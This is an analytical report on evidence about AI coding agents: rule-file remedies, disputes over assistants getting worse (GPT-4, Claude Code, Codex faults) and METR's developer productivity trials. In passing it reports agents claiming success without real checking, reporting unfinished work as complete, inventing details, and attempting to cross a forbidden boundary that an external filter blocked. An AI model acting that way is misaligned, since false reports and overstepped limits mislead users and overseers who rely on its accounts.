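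The evidence for written plans and checklists is weaker. In SWE-INTERACT, some agents' plans covered more than 80% of the final goals, but coverage dropped in their first version of the code, partly because the automated grader was more generous with plans. A good plan therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out. The experiment didn't compare agents with and without plans. The nearest test of a checklist is the repetition in every message, which raised GPT-4o's score by six points.

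The experiments on false reports and test cheating showed that a second agent can catch some of the first one's mistakes. But the first agent's write-up may mislead the second. A second agent probably helps most when it has the user's original rules and can check the work itself. Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations.

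Enforcing a rule outside the model is safer than relying on a written instruction when an agent must never break that rule. Dhuri placed a filter in front of a simulated service and recorded five attempts to cross a forbidden boundary in 90 runs. Three happened without the rule file and two with it, and the filter blocked all five. Five attempts are too few to tell whether the rule file made them rarer.

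### Why useless remedies seem to work

People usually try a remedy after an unusually bad run, and the next run tends to be better whether or not the remedy works. This effect, called regression to the mean, applies to whole weeks of work as well as single retries.

Suppose an agent always has an 80% chance of completing a task, and 1,000 developers each give it ten tasks a week. In any given week, about 121 of them will see six or fewer successes, averaging 5.7. If those 121 then add a rule file that does nothing, they will average 8 successes the next week. About 90% of them will do better than before, and many will credit the file.

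Even a harmful remedy can appear to help. If the file cut the agent's success rate to 70%, the same developers would average 7 successes the next week, and about 71% would still see an improvement. Similarly, a developer who deletes a useless rule file after an exceptionally good week will probably get worse results, so the file may seem to have helped.

Results tend to improve after a bad session, though less so when a project is hard for agents. In Tang and colleagues' logs, about half of the sessions that followed a breakdown had no breakdown themselves. A developer who tried a new trick after every bad session could therefore expect it to seem to work about half the time, even if none of the tricks had any effect.

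The effect of a fresh session is especially easy to misjudge because people start one when the current session is going badly. Laban and Hayashi avoided this problem by giving the model every instruction in each format, however well it had done before. A fair test of a remedy in daily use would compare developers who adopted it with developers who had an equally bad week and changed nothing.

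## When users say an assistant has become worse, are they right?

Since at least the spring of 2023, users have complained that AI assistants were getting worse. Several times since then, a company has investigated and found a real fault, usually in the software that runs the model or connects it to the user. For other complaints, nobody has reported finding a fault. Users can't easily tell whether an assistant has actually become worse, because rising expectations and chance streaks of failure can make an unchanged tool seem worse.

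### The dispute over GPT-4

In July 2023, a study seemed to support the complaints. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the June version's code was less likely to run without edits.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero. When the newsletter's writers tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". Neither version usually did the calculation. The March version would list the necessary divisions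 and then skip them, while the June version just answered yes or no. The coding result had a similar weakness. The June version had started to add ordinary text around its code, which stopped the output from running directly, and the researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct.

The newsletter distinguished between a model's capabilities, which come mostly from a long and expensive first stage of training, and its behavior, which developers adjust cheaply and often afterwards. It argued that the study had found a change in behavior but no loss of capability. It added that users may not notice the difference, since a prompt that worked in March can stop working in June whether the model's behavior or its capabilities have changed.

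Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the test to include numbers that were not prime. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on an even mix of primes and non-primes, so the March version was apparently doing more than that. In a workshop version of the paper, the same researchers attributed part of the fall to the June version's weaker response to requests to reason step by step. The June version did worse on this task when people asked in the usual way, but that doesn't show that it had become worse in general.

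A second wave of complaints followed in late 2023, when users said that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and returned incomplete answers, especially for code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. This ruled out an update in the following weeks, but a user who compared December with October could still have been comparing two versions. In a post that Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, OpenAI also acknowledged that only some prompts might be affected and that staff and customers could take a long time to notice the problem.

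Some users suspected that the model had learned from its training data that people work less in December. One developer found that answers were 5% shorter when the prompt gave the month as December rather than May, but Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* describes the hypothesis as unproven. In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). OpenAI therefore accepted that there was something to fix, but its statements didn't establish the cause.

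### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

The first well-documented case involving Claude came in August and September 2025, when three separate bugs affected the servers that run Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Another put broken code or odd characters into some answers, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third made the system choose lower-quality output too often.

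Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident record, dates one bug in the model Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a larger effect from 29 August. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that some users were affected more than others because routing was "sticky", so someone whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One programmer could therefore have a bad week while a colleague using the same model saw nothing unusual, and both reports would be accurate.

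Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems, and thanked users whose reports had helped it isolate the bugs. It denied a popular explanation that it lowers quality when demand is high. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes another fault earlier that summer, which affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex after it launched the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. Its usage figures and its staff's own experience showed no obvious problem, but it assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of the Codex team, describes the results.

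The company moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers. It also changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but they did find several smaller problems:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI stopped using it.
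- Results worsened each time the harness summarised a long conversation, and a growing share of sessions used such summaries.
- After failing to edit a file, the agent sometimes deleted it and tried to create it again, which could go wrong if something interrupted it.
- A bug in how the system selected words could make an answer switch languages in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

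The growing use of summaries could make Codex worse for its average user without any change to the model. Users were also connecting more outside tools to it, and in the team's tests it performed better with simple setups. So a programmer who said in October that Codex had been better in August could have been right about their own sessions but wrong to infer that OpenAI had changed the model.

The investigation also missed a fault in a change that OpenAI released on 1 October, which altered some of the settings that Codex passed to the programs it started. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch reports finding the cause and, on 8 January 2026, sending OpenAI a way to reproduce the fault. A fix followed the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. The fault produced no obvious error message. Fitch explains that the system fell back to another way of working, but only in the public builds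 and on computers with certain settings.

OpenAI's engineers had tested every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onward, including the first faulty one, 0.43, and found that they performed equally well. The test computers presumably lacked the settings that triggered the fault. The fault can't explain complaints from September, before the release of 0.43, and Fitch's account doesn't show how many users it affected. But the account does show that a careful company investigation can miss an existing regression.

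### Three faults in Claude Code in spring 2026

The best-documented dispute concerns Claude Code in March and April 2026. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Dates | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
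| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits that ran out early |
| System prompt limited the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The first change was deliberate. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so it made medium the default and announced this inside the program. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Some hadn't noticed the change. In replies to a Hacker News post by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, one user described losing about a day to poor output before discovering it. A small average loss in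 intelligence can include a much larger loss on hard tasks, where extra reasoning helps most.

The second change was meant to save money and time. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model at each step. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, to avoid processing everything again for each request. Because the cache is discarded after a period of inactivity, a conversation resumed after more than an hour would need to be processed again in full. Anthropic decided to shorten these conversations when users returned by removing old reasoning.

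The program should have deleted the agent's earlier reasoning only once. Because of the bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The agent still had its files and instructions, but no record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made strange decisions. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so the program could not use the cached copy and had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this extra processing is why some users reached their usage limits early. Users had reported that as a separate problem, but it probably had the same cause.

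The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to write a lot. Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no harm, and the company released the instruction on 16 April. In a broader set of tests run later, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on one test with the instruction. Anthropic hasn't published an explanation of the drop, but it had already observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems. People who tried the new model in its first four days couldn't separate its own weaknesses from the effect of the instruction.

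### Why tests and staff use missed the faults

Anthropic began looking into reports in early March and published its findings on 23 April. The three changes affected different users at different times. The first two overlapped for twelve days, and none was active between 10 and 16 April. Their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and the company at first had trouble distinguishing these reports from the complaints it always receives.

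Anthropic's tests had detected the loss from the lower effort setting, but the company misjudged how much its users would mind.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it appeared only after an hour's inactivity. An automated test gives an agent a task and lets it work until it finishes, without an hour-long break. Some users, however, routinely left sessions idle and returned to them later. Willison, a well-known developer, had 11 idle sessions open when he read Anthropic's account, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

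As a made-up example, suppose the bug cut the agent's success rate from 80% to 60% in affected sessions, and that one session in ten was affected. The average over all users would fall only to 78%, and a benchmark without pauses would show no fall. Someone who did half their work in resumed sessions would see their success rate drop to 70%.

Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One changed how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers couldn't reproduce it even with the public version. Many employees were also using different builds from customers. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code changes again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but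 Opus 4.6 did not.

The first set of tests was too narrow to catch the problem with the instruction about length. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the public version. OpenAI had adopted the last of these measures for Codex six months earlier.

### What one user's logs showed

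Some users collected their own evidence. The best known is Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who wrote on GitHub that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she dated the decline to February and said Claude ignored instructions and reported unfinished work as complete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes her audit of 6,852 session files. Figures from the audit also appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), posted by the GitHub user benvanik, who had Claude write the analysis.

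The logs contain 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April 2026. They show a large change in how the agent worked.

| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These logs are far better evidence than a memory of good sessions in January, because the harness recorded every action as it happened. An agent that edits files without reading them is also more likely to break something. But the logs come from real work, which changed over the same period. The developer usually ran one to three agents on two parts of a project in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in March. People who supervise ten agents probably write less careful requests than those who supervise two.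 The earliest period also has much less data, since its percentages imply about 1,200 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the last period. Claude had deleted most of the January logs.

One of the most striking figures is almost no evidence that the assistant became worse. A filter that caught the agent making excuses or stopping early was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the developer had written the filter in response to such incidents, so it may never have been triggered earlier only because it didn't exist yet.

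InfoQ considers the reported symptoms a close match for the three changes Anthropic gave as causes, but the dates fit less well. Reads per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change. The changes may have made the decline worse, but they can't have started it. Either the work had changed by then or something else had happened to Claude Code.

### What the company disputed

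The analysis's own explanation was that Anthropic had reduced how much Claude reasoned and then hidden the evidence. Claude Code had stopped showing the model's reasoning in early March. The typical block of reasoning was already 67% shorter by late February, according to the analysis's estimate, which was based on the size of a signature attached to each block.

Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, and that its absence from the saved files had probably skewed the analysis. This is a fair objection to conclusions about the weeks after the change, but it doesn't explain the shorter reasoning in February, when the text was still visible. For that period he named two product changes. One was the lower effort setting, which came in March, too late to explain it. The other fits the dates, since Opus 4.6 arrived on 9 February with "adaptive thinking", in which the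 model determines how long to reason about each step.

Hours later, after reading five transcripts from another user, Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to allow too little reasoning on some turns, even though the user had set effort to high. Claude hadn't reasoned at all on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off until the company knew more. One user replied that this made a huge difference, and another still got poor results. Anthropic's account of 23 April doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes. It may have been a fourth cause, but five transcripts without a comparison aren't enough to establish that.

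Many users also believed that Anthropic was deliberately rationing its limited computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged its infrastructure was strained but attributed the problems in Claude Code to the specific causes it had published. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it never degrades its models on purpose. It also said that its API, through which other companies' software uses the same models, was unaffected, which counts against the idea that the model itself had changed.

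Part of the disagreement is about what rationing means. Anthropic chose a default that used less computation, and it designed the deletion of old reasoning to reduce the cost of resuming a session. Users who said they were getting less reasoning than before were right. Session logs and benchmarks can't show whether the company mainly wanted to give them faster answers or to save capacity.

The log analysis included a test for rationing. If Anthropic cut reasoning when its servers were busy, there should be less of it during American working hours. Before 8 March, reasoning was about 10% longer outside the busiest hours, which weakly fits the theory. After that, it was about 18% shorter outside them, which contradicts it. The write-up nevertheless treated the greater variation from hour to hour as a sign of rationing, and on those terms almost any result could have supported the theory. The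 variation was also weak evidence because the most extreme hour contained only 13 blocks.

Outside estimates of the damage also varied widely. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Her article doesn't describe the tasks or the baseline, so this figure can't be compared with the 3% that Anthropic found on one test of one change. She also cites results from the company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This one-point difference is between two models, so it is weak evidence of whether Claude Code had declined in March.

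Still, users were right about the main point weeks before the company agreed. Nolan writes that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users felt "gaslit", and when the company did admit a problem, not all of them were convinced it was over.

### Independent trackers

Users can't rerun last month's version of a commercial agent, but someone who tests it every day can compare new results with old ones. MarginLab began testing Claude Code daily after the faults of 2025. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's aim of detecting statistically significant declines. MarginLab runs the newest public version of Claude Code, without a custom harness, on a fixed set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Even a flawed benchmark can help detect declines, because the flaws in its tasks stay the same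 from day to day.

Pass rates vary by chance, which makes it hard to tell whether an assistant has become worse. With 50 tasks a day, the pass rate has to move by about 13.8 points before MarginLab counts the change as significant, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with a week of results and 2.3 with four weeks. In early 2026 the tracker showed a significant fall of about 4% over a month, as qwesr123 pointed out in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*. Such a result is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the model, the harness or the servers caused the fall.

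Such a tracker would probably have missed two of the three faults of spring 2026. The instruction about length lasted four days, or 200 test runs. With that many runs, the threshold would be about 6 or 7 points, so a drop of 3 points would be indistinguishable from random variation. The deletion bug wouldn't have shown up in any number of runs unless some of them paused for an hour. The lower effort setting lasted nearly five weeks, so the tracker would have had a reasonable chance of detecting it if the test runs used the default setting and the tasks were hard enough to need the extra reasoning.

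Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* logs daily results for both agents, which helps to identify errors caused by the testing equipment. If both agents' results fell on the same day, the equipment would be the most likely cause. However, Brown sells access to such tools and so has an interest in the results.

### Complaints with no published fault

Many complaints are never investigated. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading*, a user begins with "Maybe it's me" and then describes slow, vague answers that had been getting worse for a month. The opening post gives no example that an engineer could rerun. In another thread, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, users agree with each other but describe different problems. Some say the program hangs, one asks whether there is an outage, and others say the answers have become worse. Anyone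 who counted the agreeing replies would be treating all of these as evidence of the same decline.

Companies' own wording adds to the confusion. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic posted a notice about failed requests titled *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), and deployed a fix within minutes of posting it. Nothing in the notice suggests that the answers users did receive were worse.

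Other complaints follow new releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and within a day some paying users were calling it a step backwards. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collects their comments from Hacker News. One user said that Opus had got worse, and described an agent that ran a set of tests, searched the output for "PASS", and overlooked the tests that had failed. The user could check this failure, but it doesn't show that an earlier version would have done better. The site documents the downsides of AI, so it had reason to select comments from unhappy users, although it mentions that others defended the new models.

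A new model can also be better on average but worse for a particular person. If someone has spent months adapting prompts to the old model's behavior, those prompts may no longer work, a problem that AI as Normal Technology warned about in 2023. That person's complaint is accurate even if the new model scores higher on a benchmark.

### How often the complaints are right

The confirmed cases don't show that users are usually right, because companies investigate only the largest waves of complaints and are more likely to publish a detailed account when they find something. Smaller complaints are neither confirmed nor refuted. Even when an investigation finds nothing, users may still be right, as the Codex fault that lasted until January 2026 shows.

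Complaints are constant, so some will coincide with any fault that occurs. Suppose a product has a real fault in one week out of five. If people complain every week regardless, a complaint doesn't change the chance of a fault that week, which remains 20%. A sudden rise in complaints is more informative. If one occurs in 60% of the weeks with a fault and 5% of the weeks without, then three out of four rises will occur in a week with a fault. These rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. To estimate them, a company would have to examine a random sample of weeks, including quiet ones, with equal care.

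The content of users' reports mattered as well as their number. Anthropic said that people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults of 2026. Tibo describes reports that engineers could trace to particular hardware as especially valuable. Fitch's report led to a fix within a day because it included the cause and a way to reproduce the problem.

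## Can developers tell whether AI makes them faster?

Programmers who say that AI doubles their speed are comparing the time they spent with a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well experienced developers make this comparison and found that they were badly wrong. But the tools they used are now long out of date, and METR had problems when it tried to repeat the test with newer ones.

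### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

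Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

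The researchers measured the effect of AI as a percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Before any adjustment, tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed. But those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. Adjusting for this reduced the increase to 19%. The confidence interval, the range of plausible values given chance variation, was 2% to 39%.

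The developers had expected AI to save time, and after the study they still believed it had. Experts asked to predict the result were even further off. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
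| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

Earlier trials had given the experts good reason to be optimistic. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites one in which developers with GitHub Copilot completed a task 56% faster, and a set of field experiments in which output rose by 26% on average. But the first trial's task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most professional work. The field experiments counted pull requests (sets of changes that a developer submits for review), and a developer can raise that number by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR's developers defined their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so they couldn't inflate the result by splitting tasks when they had AI.

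### Why AI might have slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

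The screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Waiting took up only 4% of their time, so faster models alone would not have removed the slowdown.

One objection is that the developers lacked practice with the tools. Only seven of the 16 (44%) had used Cursor before the study. Those seven were slowed down by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This evidence is rather weak, because seven people is a small sample and people may need more than 50 hours to learn when to rely on a tool.

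The experiment could also have encouraged people to use AI too much. Some developers said it had, but those who reported normal use had a similar slowdown. Developers may also have done more work on each task when AI was available. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work, but those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

The developers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI. This could have biased the result, but probably in AI's favor, since they expected it to help. The researchers also got similar results when they measured the outcome in other ways.

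The sample of only 16 developers is a more serious limitation, because it leaves a confidence interval that barely excludes zero. Almost everything about the setting also favored the human over the AI. Becker and colleagues said that people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might get large speedups from the same tools. They also expected that more reliable AI could speed up even the experts in the trial. The result is therefore poor evidence about anyone using an agent in late 2026, though it is good evidence about these developers in early 2025.

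### Why the developers didn't notice

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones in advance. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. Squaring these figures shows that the predictions accounted for only about 35% and 41% of the variation in actual times. The average task took two hours, and a 19% increase on that is about 23 minutes. The forecasts were too uncertain for anyone to detect a difference of that size on a single task.

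Random errors of this kind should largely cancel out over many tasks, but the developers' errors didn't because on average they favored AI. Expectations probably played a part, as they did for the people who believed a sham AI system had helped them with word puzzles. The developers learned very little from experience, since their estimate moved only from 24% to 20% over the study.

Developers may also have misjudged the time because the work felt easier. Some said that working with AI was less tiring, and two easy hours can feel shorter than a hard hour and a half. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers had knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier. If some did, they may have had a good reason to keep using the tool despite misjudging the time.

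### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many open-source developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial included 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

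| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect. Some people still shared the figures online as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) aims to correct this misreading.

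METR distrusts the figures, mainly because the study was missing some developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even when METR offered to pay them for tasks they chose themselves. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

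A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. Across all ten, AI would save 30%. If the developer submits only the first six because the other four would be miserable without AI, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 10%.

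Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

Selection bias usually distorts anecdotes, but in this case it weakened METR's trial, because many AI enthusiasts declined to take part. Enthusiasts therefore had reason to say that the trial's numbers didn't reflect their experience. This doesn't show that their own estimates of AI's effect on their speed were right.

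Agents also made time harder to measure. Several developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. Suppose a developer needs 45 minutes for each of two tasks by hand, and an agent needs an hour for each. If two agents work at once, they finish both tasks in an hour instead of an hour and a half. A record of time per task would show each task taking 33% longer with AI, even though the developer saved a third of the total time.

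METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It thinks the true speedup was probably at least as large as the one it measured, and is working on other study designs, such as shorter and more intensive trials.

An outside analyst used data released by METR to try to estimate how much the missing tasks mattered. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a 6% speedup across the whole sample, with a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps most, even if they are wrong about how much. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others, partly because it produced a larger difference, and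 didn't estimate the uncertainty.

TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped in the best cases in the data. This gave an estimated speedup of about 20%. The assumptions were meant to favor AI, but the figure isn't an upper limit, because tasks that people refuse to do by hand could easily have larger gains than any task they agreed to submit.

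### Faster work and more valuable work

In May 2026 METR published a survey, conducted from February to April, of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of AI's effect on the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Both answers can be right, because AI changes which tasks people do. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project.

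Suppose a programmer normally does 40 hours of important work a week. With AI, they spend 30 hours on important work that would have taken 36 by hand, and ten hours on dashboards that would have taken 60. They have done 96 hours' worth of work in 40, so they can truthfully say they are 2.4 times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as six hours of important work, the week's output is worth 42 hours of important work instead of 40, an increase of 5%.

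If AI lets someone attempt a valuable project that was previously out of reach, counting the hours saved on routine tasks will miss most of the benefit. Saving time with AI can also cause problems that only appear later. *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used it for explanations instead of handing over the work.

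METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking their estimates were more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may leave less room for AI to help. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody measured how much value the employees produced.

METR looked closely at seven people who had given answers of ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. Two had made work public that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others gave descriptions of what the agents could do that seemed doubtful. One person appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as greater speed or output than greater value. The last two gave too little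 information to judge. None of the seven claims was clearly supported, though some of the work could have had value that outsiders couldn't see.

Only about 2% of the people who were emailed took the survey, so it probably overrepresents those with strong feelings about AI. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the second trial. Someone who works three times as fast needs 67% less time, but the most favorable end of the interval for METR's returning developers was 38% less, or about 1.6 times as fast. Newer tools, the enthusiasts missing from the trial, and exaggeration may each explain some of the difference.

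### What company records show

Researchers can use company records to measure developers' output without relying on how fast developers feel. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used such records to study Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimated they would have otherwise, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The study found no clear sign that the gain faded within four months. The engineers already had AI tools in their editors, so the estimate covers only the added effect of a command-line agent.

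Engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt the agents, and those who did may have been about to become more productive anyway. As a check, the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened three months earlier, and found almost no effect (−1.1%). They also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. Some of this difference may come from the type of work, because a week of small, simple changes offers more chances to use an agent and also produces more pull requests. Microsoft sells one of the tools, which is another reason for caution.

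More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records from 718 companies up to March 2026, comparing companies that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of completed work items and projects didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

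Chen and Stratton trace this gap to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more of the code needed revision. A developer can therefore be right that they produced a change in half the time, but easily miss the extra time a colleague spent reviewing it.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study by Demirer and colleagues, in which AI tools were associated with larger gains in commits than in projects or releases. The study also found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use.

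Coding is also only part of a software project. In a company survey described in *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), 89.4% of developers said their AI tool contributed moderately or significantly to their efficiency. But code-related tasks take up only 30 to 40% of project time, according to the paper. If they take up 35% and AI triples their speed, the project finishes 23% sooner. Even if they took no time at all, the project would finish only 35% sooner, unless AI also sped up planning, meetings and reviews.

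Studies that seem to disagree may be measuring different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across research on coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. They conclude that the tools can support productivity, but the evidence doesn't allow a simple answer for every setting.

### Newer models

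Most randomised trials predate current agents. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 suitable studies of productivity, ten of them randomised. Six of the 14 tested GitHub Copilot, and two tested Cursor.

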